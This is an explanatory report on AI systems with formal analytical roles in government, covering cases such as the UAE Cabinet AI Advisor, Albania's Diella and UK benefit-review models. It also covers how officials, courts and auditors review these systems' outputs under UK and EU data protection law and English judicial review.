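# AI systems with formal analytical roles in government, and how their outputs are audited

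## What a formal analytical role is

Government agencies use AI systems to help decide individual cases and to assess laws and programmes. Some systems estimate which benefit claims contain an error or which defendants will miss a court date. Others summarise and assess policy papers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) covers methods ranging from a simple regression formula to a large language model, an AI system that produces text. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that most risk tools now used in criminal justice rely on older statistical techniques rather than machine learning.

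An AI system has a formal analytical role when an official procedure requires someone to produce, consult or record its output before a decision. A chatbot has no such role when a caseworker asks it to explain a regulation, because she could have asked a colleague, or nobody, and the file would look the same. If her office's software will not let her close a claim until a risk score appears on the screen, the scoring system has a formal role, even if she ignores the score. The chatbot may well influence her more. But a court or an auditor can later examine the rule that requires the score, and usually a record of it, whereas there is probably no rule or record for the chat.

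### Five marks of a formal role

Five features of a procedure show how formal the role is:

1. The procedure requires the output, so that no decision can issue without it.
2. The output enters the file, where a claimant's lawyer or a judge can later find it.
3. The output sets the default, meaning the option that stands unless an official chooses another.
4. The output triggers an action, such as a letter or a stopped payment, before any official has confirmed it.
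5. An official who departs from the output must justify doing so.

Either of the first two is enough to make a role formal. The others govern how much weight the output carries.

A hypothetical benefits office extends its software in four steps. At first the software only sorts incoming forms into queues, and a clerk can move a misplaced form with one click. A year later it also scores each claim by the estimated likelihood that it contains an overpayment, and caseworkers must open the score before they decide. Next, for any score above 20 per cent, the screen preselects "suspend and investigate", and a caseworker who wants to pay must type a reason. Finally, the office lets the software suspend payments overnight, and a caseworker sees the claim only if the claimant objects.

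| Step | Required | In the file | Sets the default | Triggers an action | Departure needs reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Yes | No | Only for the queue | Only routing | No |
| Scoring | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recommending | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deciding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the payment has stopped |

A claimant's legal position can depend on whether an AI system recommends or decides. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that, in the United Kingdom, specific statutory safeguards let a person who faces a significant and solely automated decision demand human intervention and contest the result. Those safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if the AI output materially influenced it.

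In real procedures, some of these marks are stronger than others. In New Jersey, an algorithm scores arrested defendants on the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and a separate set of rules turns the scores and the charge into a recommendation on release. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), a judge must consider the recommendation but is not bound by it, and must explain in writing any order that departs from it. The recommendation is a weak default, since a recommendation to detain creates no presumption that the defendant has to overcome, though the judge may treat it as sufficient evidence for detention. The duty to explain has some force. The appellate judges sent C.W.'s case back partly because the trial judge had released him without addressing the recommendation, and in *State v. Baker* (2017) the Supreme Court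 of New Jersey sent back another case because it lacked a written explanation. The duty also makes following the recommendation less work than departing from it.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse see a score for the family, and a sufficiently high score automatically marks the referral for investigation. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the mark as a default that staff do not have to follow. They followed it in 61 per cent of marked referrals between December 2016 and November 2018.

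### Case scores and policy analysis

All of these examples concern case scores, which are numbers or categories that a system assigns to one person, claim or file. Policy analysis instead assesses a law, programme or situation. The AI advisor that the United Arab Emirates has given its Cabinet is an example. An agency can often compare a case score with what later happened, but it often cannot do this with policy analysis because of the question that the analysis tries to answer.

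Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference with rain. A person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only a prediction. A person who faces a drought and considers paying for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Write x for the decision, Y for the outcome (rain) and π for the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the decision then changes the payoff by

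dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂x).

The term ∂π/∂x is the direct value of an act, and ∂Y/∂x is the act's effect on the outcome Y. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on rain, so only its direct value matters. That value depends on whether it rains, so a forecast of Y is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance has no direct value, so the decision to perform one depends on its effect on rain, which a forecast does not supply.

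Checking a benefit claim for errors is close to the umbrella case, since the check does not alter whether the claim contained an error. Suppose instead that a system advises ministers that ending a benefit after six months will move 10,000 people into work. The government makes the change, and two years later 8,000 more people have jobs. Nobody can tell from that figure whether the analysis was too optimistic, or even right about the direction, because an unobservable number of those people would have found work anyway. Liu and colleagues set out this "fundamental problem of causal inference" in standard notation. Each person has one outcome under the policy, Y(1), and another without it, Y(0), and the data contain only one of the two. An experiment that assigns many people at random can recover the average difference, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], but a government that changes a national law for everyone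 at once has no comparison group.

Some policy analysis also has no measurable outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make this point about law, where the correctness of a legal opinion is harder to measure than whether someone missed a court date. An auditor can still check the quotations and arithmetic in a policy analysis, and can compare a forecast of next year's claimant numbers with the actual count, but these checks may leave the conclusion untested.

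Case scores can also raise the causal question. If the benefits office has 50 places with a debt adviser, it could give them to the tenants most likely to lose their homes, or to the tenants whose chances the adviser would improve most. A risk score ranks people by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help for someone with recorded characteristics X. Choosing the tenants who would benefit most requires ranking them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected effect of help. The two rankings can differ, so an office using a very accurate risk score may still give places to people for whom advice comes too late.

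### Predictions, recommendations and errors

A system usually turns a prediction, which is an estimate of likelihood, into a recommendation for action by applying a threshold, such as suspending a payment if the estimated risk exceeds t. The data don't determine t, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative because it trades one kind of mistake against another. A recommendation can also differ greatly from what the prediction would suggest, as in C.W.'s case in New Jersey. On scales from one to six, he scored one for missing court and two for new crime, but the report still read "Release Not Recommended". The Appellate Division noted that the document did not explain how the recommendation was reached. The defence suspected that the charge, attempted sexual assault of a child, had triggered it automatically, but the judges did not have enough information to tell. The scores also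 left out his juvenile record, which included a sentence of three years' confinement.

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 contain an overpayment, and the 20 per cent threshold flags 100 claims. Of the flagged claims, 30 contain an overpayment and 70 are correct, which makes them false positives. The 20 overpayments the system misses are false negatives. If the office lowers the threshold to 5 per cent, the system might flag 200 claims and miss only 10 overpayments, but it would produce 160 false positives. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these errors, because a system that never flagged anything would classify 95 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 91 per cent at the 20 per cent threshold.

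A system is well calibrated if its stated likelihoods match the observed frequencies. Among claims scored at 30 per cent, about 30 in 100 should turn out to contain an overpayment. In this example, a system that scored every claim at 5 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between claims. Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six American pretrial tools. Few validation studies report calibration.

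All these counts depend on ground truth, the correct answer or later outcome against which someone judges the output. Agencies usually have a stand-in for it on record. Courts record arrests rather than crimes, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police officers a district has. Hospitals in the United States have billing records, so widely used tools predict patients' future costs in place of their medical need. The benefits office uses an investigator's finding, which may be mistaken.

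Another difficulty is selective labels, which means that outcomes are visible only for cases that officials treated in a particular way. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if a judge released him. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same gap in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for referrals that the agency investigated. If the benefits office investigates only flagged claims, its records will contain the 70 false positives but none of the 20 false negatives, and the system will appear never to miss an error. The office can fix this cheaply by also investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, but a court can hardly release a random sample of the defendants whom its judges consider dangerous.

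### Officials and the bodies they answer to

Most formal roles include human review, in which a named official examines an output before it takes effect. Researchers call a decision against the system's recommendation an override. An override may correct the machine or introduce a new mistake, and the number of overrides does not show which. Agreement is just as ambiguous, because a caseworker may have exercised judgment by studying the claim and reaching the same view as the system, or shown deference by clicking through without looking. Automation bias is reliance on automated advice despite available signs that it is wrong, as when a caseworker suspends a payment because of a score even though a payslip in the file plainly contradicts the income figure behind it. Selective adherence is a different failing, in which a caseworker accepts high scores for some claimants, such as those with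 foreign names, but questions them for everyone else.

Whether anyone can make her explain herself is a matter of accountability, which Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences because they separate being held to account from merely handing over information. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish but can expose a fault that parliament then takes up with the minister.

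On this definition, transparency is useful but not sufficient. If the benefits office publishes its scoring formula, critics can examine it, but no particular body has to, and nobody has to answer questions about it. An accountability gap exists when a decision harms someone and nobody can be made to explain the decision, correct it or compensate the person harmed. In the invented office, this could happen if the caseworker blamed the score, the managers blamed the caseworker, and the company that built the software pointed to a contract that says officials make all decisions.

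### What each kind of evidence can answer

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to merge when debating these systems: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than officials do, and whether officials decide better when they have it. A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the next. For example, a tool can predict better than judges but have no effect on their decisions because they ignore it.

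Official documents show what role a government has created and what staff are supposed to do, and legal and theoretical arguments address who ought to answer for a decision, but neither can measure how people behave. Experiments can measure this by giving the same cases to people with and without the machine's advice, which isolates the effect of the advice. However, many of the participants are members of the public who read short, tidy case descriptions, whereas a judge has police reports, lawyers and a defendant in front of her.

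Field studies follow real officials, but they have to account for selective labels and for the other considerations that go into a decision besides prediction. A judge passing sentence, for example, also weighs what the offender deserves. Tests of language models count errors on tasks with known answers, which gives little evidence of whether an official would have caught those errors. Audits check a system and its use against stated criteria, so their scope is limited by those criteria and by the auditor's access to records. Official inquiries can reconstruct in detail how a wrong output came to affect a person's bank account. But because they start from a known failure, they cannot show how often officials elsewhere stopped a similar error in time.

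## What governments have set up so far

Governments have given AI systems very different roles. The United Arab Emirates uses one to analyse Cabinet business, Albania has given one the title of minister, and the United Kingdom uses several to sort benefit claims and messages. Most public information about these systems comes from official announcements, answers to parliamentary questions and entries in a government register. These sources are better evidence of the systems' intended powers than of their actual use or accuracy.

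### The cabinet advisor in the United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, it would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the board of every federal body and government company. It would support decision-making, analyse the councils' decisions immediately and give technical advice. The announcement did not explain what membership means for software, or whether a board could validly decide without its input.

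In September 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisors that analyse policies, laws and programmes before the Cabinet. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject, relate it to practice abroad and to national priorities, and make recommendations. The system will also follow up on decisions and their implementation. The government calls it agentic AI, a term for software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision.

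The Advisor analyses policy, so officials will find some of its forecasts, such as a programme's cost, easier to check than others. Its recommendations draw on a closed list of approved inputs and sources. This makes it easier to trace a claim to a document, but whoever approves the list can shape the conclusions. If the list includes a ministry's own evaluation of a programme but not a critical study by outside researchers, a recommendation could be faithful to its sources and still be one-sided. The statement does not identify who approves the sources.

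At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a separate system for issuing its decisions, with support from agentic AI and the Advisor. The stated aims are continuity of work and speed. The system might only format and circulate texts that ministers have already agreed. Or it might prepare decisions between meetings that take effect unless a minister objects, so its output could trigger an action before anyone confirmed it. The statement mentions "a governed framework" but does not describe it, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of system the Cabinet approved.

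The statement mentions confidentiality and cybersecurity, but not an outside auditor, a review of the analysis by a named official, or a plan to publish the analysis. A press statement could omit an auditor who exists, but the government's wider programme for agentic AI relies on internal assessment. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* describes a framework in which each ministry or federal body forms a team under its own minister or head. That team moves at least half of the body's services and operations to agentic AI and sets the targets and indicators for evaluating the change. Because the people who run the systems also choose the criteria, this is not an audit, though it may be useful management.

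It is also unclear how the advisory member of 2025 relates to the Advisor of 2026, since the official launch statement does not mention the earlier system. Middle East AI News, a newsletter produced with AI assistance, connects the two and traces both to an earlier project that used AI in drafting laws. One passage in the newsletter describes a 70 per cent increase in the speed of lawmaking as the project's design goal, while another describes it as the project's result.

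Irish government departments have different rules on using AI. The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026) quotes the finance minister on his department's interim strategy, under which staff should use AI only as an aid and not to generate official content. The rule covers memos for Government, the papers that ministers bring to cabinet. The transport department allows AI to produce first drafts of some official documents, which staff then review, edit and approve. The health department does not allow generative AI in official work unless a business case has been approved.

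These rules keep a named official responsible for every document, but they can also make AI's influence hard to see. A minister who reads an Irish memo may not know that a chatbot suggested half of its arguments, although the children's department requires staff to disclose AI-generated content. In the Emirates, the Advisor produces a separate recommendation. If the Cabinet's secretariat keeps a copy, someone with access could later compare it with the decision.

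### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, Albania's public services portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the portal, built the chatbot. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister in his new cabinet. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes his promise that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". According to Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), Diella's tasks as minister included evaluating procurement nationwide and deciding who wins public tenders.

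A system that chose the winners would be deciding cases, the strongest role in the earlier benefits office example. But five months after the appointment, Shehu reported that Diella was still technically a chatbot. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told her there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. By August 2026, the stated plan was also more limited. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella was eventually meant to help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but notes that the government had not yet fully explained how.

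Albanian law already provides for some AI in procurement, though not for an AI minister who awards contracts. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, examines amendments to the procurement law from 2024, the year before Diella's appointment. They permit AI systems to do four things:

- support the drafting of requests for proposals;
- support electronic auctions and the dynamic purchasing system, an electronic procedure for repeated purchases;
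- freeze or unfreeze a tender automatically in response to a complaint;
- monitor whether suppliers carry out their contracts.

The third use could affect bidders immediately, because software that unfreezes a tender by mistake might let an authority sign a contract before anyone has dealt with the complaint.

Brojka criticises the amendments for not specifying how the government will buy and monitor such a system, or which institution will be liable for its errors. She asked AKSHI about this but had received no answer before publishing. From public information and her own enquiries, she understands that AKSHI will procure a different AI system for tenders. If so, Diella's record as a chatbot is weak evidence of how the tool that handles bids will perform. Brojka regards the announcement as political communication, close to public relations.

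The government has said Diella's decisions will be auditable, according to IntelliNews. However, *Accession by Algorithm* notes that the prime minister's office and executive agencies such as AKSHI supervise the system, and that no parliamentary committee is responsible for it. In Bovens's terms, the announced minister has no clear forum. Courts still hold people and institutions responsible. When the actor Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice for the avatar, she named the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama as defendants, but not Diella. The government rejects her claim.

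AKSHI is under criminal investigation. Shehu reports that in December 2025 Albania's special court against corruption ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials. IntelliNews, drawing on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Prosecutors have charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies. As of August 2026 they had indicted none of them, and Diella's development was not among the tenders under suspicion.

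The investigation is therefore no evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but it does weaken Rama's argument that an AI minister can remove corruptible people from the tender process. People still choose the software supplier, the data and the criteria for judging bids, and a dishonest official could use any of these choices to favour a company. Brojka adds that even if everyone now in charge of the system were honest, a model trained on records of past tenders could learn to favour companies that had won through hidden corruption.

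### Choosing benefit claims for review in the United Kingdom

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model, which learns patterns from past cases, to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review. Universal Credit is a benefit for people on low incomes. In these Targeted Case Reviews, staff re-examine existing claims to find fraud and error. By March 2025, about 6,000 staff were carrying out the reviews and had completed 1.15 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

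The department started without such a model. DWP's *TCR Update* (2022) describes an early stage in which staff reviewed claims chosen at random. They then planned to review claims that met certain "risk rules" and compare the two groups on how many claims were incorrect and how much money was involved. The random group shows how many errors staff would find without targeting. In December 2024, the junior minister Andrew Western told Parliament that the department did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select claims (*Universal Credit*, 2024). The two documents need not conflict, since a fixed rule can pick out every claim with some feature without producing a score. The department may also have changed its method in between.

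International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial in which a model helps the Department for Work and Pensions select claims for review, while staff decide whether a payment should change. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said that existing safeguards and equality standards apply, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The article does not give the expected level of performance or mention a random comparison group. The department keeps some selection criteria confidential so that people cannot game them, so a claimant may be unable to find out why the model picked her claim or challenge a mistaken reason.

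Critics object to the number of reviews that find no payment error. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, puts the share that do find one at 21 per cent. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives an official figure of 20 per cent for 2024–25, which was below the department's expectation. These numbers are a baseline for the new model more than evidence against it, since the official figure covers a year in which, on Western's account, no algorithm scored the claims. If the model raised the share to 40 per cent, every 100 reviews would affect 60 people whose payments were correct, compared with 79 at the Lab's figure.

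A review burdens claimants even when it ends well, so the promise that staff make the final decision does not fully answer the critics. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department demands documents from claimants with minimal explanation. For the first empirical study of the scheme, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had gone through a review. Interviews on this scale can reveal problems that payment statistics miss, but they cannot show how common those problems are.

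An older model at the department shows another limit of human review. The Universal Credit Advances model scores requests for an advance, a loan that new claimants can get while they wait for their first payment. It sends requests it classes as high risk to an employee, who approves or refuses them. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. This means the differences were unlikely to be due to chance, but not necessarily that they were large or unjustified. Redactions in the published version hide which age groups and nationalities the model selected more often.

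The department saw no immediate concern of unfair treatment, partly because a person always makes the decision. But that person can correct mistakes only in the cases the model refers. Suppose foreign and British claimants make false requests equally often, but the model refers foreign claimants twice as often. Even if staff judge every referred case perfectly, honest foreign claimants will face twice as many checks, and more of the false requests from British claimants will get through.

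In a 2025 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the department described the Advances model as about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the then permanent secretary put the direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them. Neither figure shows how many people with valid requests had to wait for a check because the model flagged them.

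### The British transparency register

Under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies add a record to a public register for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public. The technology minister Ian Murray wrote in *Public Sector* (2025) that departments and their arm's-length bodies have been required to do this since February 2024.

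A good record explains how a tool works, and one of the department's does this for software that checks the messages Universal Credit claimants send through their online journals, about two million a month, for signs of a risk of harm. According to the record, as quoted in PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the software searches each message for words and phrases with different weights, which it uses to predict the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the software adds an urgent flag and marks it as the model's. Staff can add their own flags, which the department can use to retrain the model. An auditor could learn a good deal by comparing the model's flags with those of the staff, who did all the flagging before the tool was introduced.

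Other entries are less informative. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* covers one tool that labels incoming documents and another that lists potentially vulnerable claimants. Analysts are assigned to assess the daily list before passing it on, but under "Human review" the record states that staff "are expected to assess each document" and situation case by case. That does not show how much time staff have for each document or how often they change a label.

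The register is also incomplete. In *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer from February 2026, Murray was asked how many AI tools central government was using. He gave no number, explaining that no single mandatory mechanism counts every operational tool. In another answer that month, also titled *Government Departments* (2026), he was asked about a register of AI systems and pointed to the transparency standard, which the government is still introducing in phases. Without a total, nobody can work out what share of the tools in use have a record.

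A total would also depend on what people count. In its 2025 report on overpayments, the National Audit Office counted one machine-learning model that the DWP had deployed and four more in development and testing. That count seems to leave out the tools for journal messages and letters, which also influence how staff treat a claimant.

The standard is government policy, not law, and Murray explained that the government enforces it through control of spending. Before a team receives money for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record. This gives central government some leverage over new purchases, but it may have less effect on tools that a department builds with its existing staff and money. A commitment at the start of a project also does not ensure that anyone updates the record when the tool changes. Responsibility for the work has become less certain too.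 The government has abolished Murray's department, and the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) criticises ministers for failing to explain who now leads digital reform. There are also no annual figures for digital transformation spending.

The Responsible AI Advisory Panel, a pilot body with members from industry, universities and civil society, provides some outside scrutiny. It first met in March 2026. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, its chair, Tennison (2026), says it advises projects, ministers and the central AI team. She also reports that public bodies find it hard to test language models' answers, especially without a set of questions and good answers for comparison. The panel can challenge a project early, which auditors rarely do, but as an advisory body it does not check systems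 already in use against fixed criteria.

### How the systems compare on the five marks

The table shows which of the five marks of a formal role each system has. "Not stated" means that the official statements, records and reports discussed above do not make this clear.

| System | Required | In the file | Sets the default | Triggers an action | Departure needs reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
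| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Apparently, for each subject | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| UAE system for issuing decisions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Possibly | Not stated |
| Diella, as a chatbot | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI under Albania's 2024 amendments | No, only permitted | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if it freezes tenders | Not stated |
| Universal Credit selection trial | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A review, perhaps after an official's check | Not stated |
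| Universal Credit Advances model | Apparently | Not stated | Not stated | A check by an employee | Not stated |
| Journal message tool | Not stated | Yes, as a marked flag | Not stated | An urgent flag | Not stated |

On this evidence, the Cabinet AI Advisor probably has a formal role, because its advisors assess every subject that comes before the Cabinet. Diella does not, despite its title. The journal message tool, which has no title and works by weighting words, produces the clearest record of its output.

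None of the documents requires officials to give reasons when they depart from a system's output, though New Jersey requires this of judges. Unless ministers record their reasons anyway, an auditor may be unable to tell why they rejected one of the Advisor's recommendations.

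## What the law asks of an official who follows a machine's advice

In Britain and the European Union, data protection law gives people special rights over solely automated decisions. These rights usually do not apply when an official makes the decision, but it is harder to tell whether they apply when an official signs the decision but hardly examines it.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to detect fraud. The model flags a woman's claim because it wrongly matches her with a stranger who has the same name and a full-time job. A caseworker opens the file, ignores the payslips that would expose the mistake, and upholds the flag after two minutes. The office stops her payments. She can usually bring an ordinary appeal, whether or not a machine played a part. What else she can legally demand depends on where she lives, and officials may not comply in practice.

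### Article 22C and meaningful human involvement

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* lists the exceptions, which were decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by domestic law, or made with the person's consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

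The new Article 22C applies to a decision that uses personal data, has a legal or similarly significant effect, and involves no meaningful human involvement. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A stricter rule covers sensitive information such as health data. An office that uses health data to decide on a disability benefit may leave the decision to a machine only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent, or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest.

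Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, so the claimant's rights under Article 22C depend on whether the official's two-minute check counts as meaningful involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from LOTI, a technology body for London's councils, explains that human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that data protection law can also require review in its own right. The first role gives an office a reason to describe even a brief check as meaningful.

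The Act does not define "meaningful", though it tells organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, the automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has proposed criteria in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

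- assess the decision while she can still change the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The official should review every decision, since spot checks leave some people's cases unreviewed, and the organisation should keep a record of her involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement.

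The ICO sets no minimum time for a human review. The caseworker in the example presumably had the authority to reject the flag, and she acted before the payments stopped. But she ignored the payslips, so the claimant can argue that she did not consider the relevant data. The office could reply by citing one of the ICO's own examples, in which an HR manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from a clocking-in system. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement but does not say how thorough the review was. The Act also lets the Secretary of State settle the question by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

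The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so an official who has that opportunity but never uses it is enough to meet the test. The difference suggests that Parliament expected ordinary public bodies to do more than give an official the chance to intervene.

If the claimant wins this argument, she can demand information about the decision and have a person look at it again. But she may never get to make the argument, because an office that considers its review meaningful has no reason to send her an Article 22C notice, and she may not know that a model flagged her. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, report that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in September 2026 that people will find it harder to challenge a decision if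 they do not know AI influenced it. The committee recommended a dedicated AI Act.

### The duty to inquire in English law

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) points out that automation bias is most relevant when an official works alongside an automated process. This arrangement can also take a decision outside Article 22C. The claimant may then need judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

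The most important duty here comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, a 1970s case that Huq applies to AI. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils, with comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils in the short time before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old one.

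Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked two questions about the order:

1. Did the minister ask himself the right question? He had to decide whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, which is different from whether the selection procedure would be satisfactory.
2. Did he take reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it? He knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

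Later courts have set a high threshold for finding a breach. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court explained that the authority itself mainly decides what to inquire into and how far. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have believed it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must also be so central that the decision is irrational without it. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

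None of these cases was about AI. Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. An official who glances at a score before interviewing a claimant for an hour would need to know less about the score than one who acts on it directly.

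Paul Craig, in his textbook *Administrative Law*, favours a more demanding duty when AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig questions whether the usual rationality standard is enough, and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the usual standard can provide this closer review, because what information a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. If an office relies heavily on fraud flags, their error rate may become central information, and a judge can demand it without adopting a new test.

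The disagreement would matter most if the office had only a little evidence that the matching software was reliable. Suppose the supplier tested the software on 200 claims and reported few errors, and the office made no further checks. On Huq's approach, the claimant would have to show that no reasonable office could have been satisfied with this test. Under the closer review that Craig suggests, a judge could examine whether the test was good enough. Huq's approach fits existing case law more easily, but it places a heavy burden on a claimant who has probably never seen the test results.

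In the two-minute case, she may not need either argument. The caseworker had to decide whether she had undeclared income, and ignoring the payslips already in the file is arguably a breach of the ordinary duty. The wider argument about reliability would be more useful to someone whose file contained nothing to contradict a wrong flag. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers the same duty, along with equality law, as a way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect information about how their systems work overall. An office that never counted its false positives might face such a challenge. If the claimant wins, the court can normally set the decision aside and make the office decide again.

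The Tameside duty is also broader than Article 22C, which covers only decisions about a particular person. The minister in Tameside was deciding how to organise a whole area's schools. So in principle, a court could put Lord Diplock's two questions to a British minister who relied on an AI system's analysis of a programme without asking whether it was reliable.

The law may change. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has chosen public-sector automated decisions as one of ten new projects, according to Local Government Lawyer.

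### When the score is the decision in EU law

The European Union still has Article 22, which closely resembles the rule that Britain has abandoned. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies only to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or other significant effects. A company that produces only a score can seemingly avoid the rule, and so can a company that has an employee sign the decision.

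In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited this way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will meet future payment commitments, and lenders use the result. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court supported this conclusion with the fact that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases".

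A claimant relying on the ICO's criteria needs to know what the reviewer did in her case, but under the SCHUFA test she can use evidence of how often a bad score leads to a bad result. If caseworkers uphold 97 of every 100 fraud flags, she has a good argument that the flag was the decision. The argument would be weaker in Allegheny County, where staff followed the default in 61 per cent of marked referrals. The office could reply that its flags are accurate, but that may be no defence, because the court considered how much the outcome depends on the score.

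A claimant could demand more in the EU than in Britain. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court read the EU's Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An EU claimant could therefore argue that the office had no right to let the flag decide her claim. But Britain's Article 22C generally allows such a decision and gives the claimant ways to respond.

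Her argument has two weaknesses. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, so a court might rule differently on a benefits office that produces its own flags. National law with suitable safeguards can also authorise automated decisions, so she would need to check whether her country has such a law for benefits.

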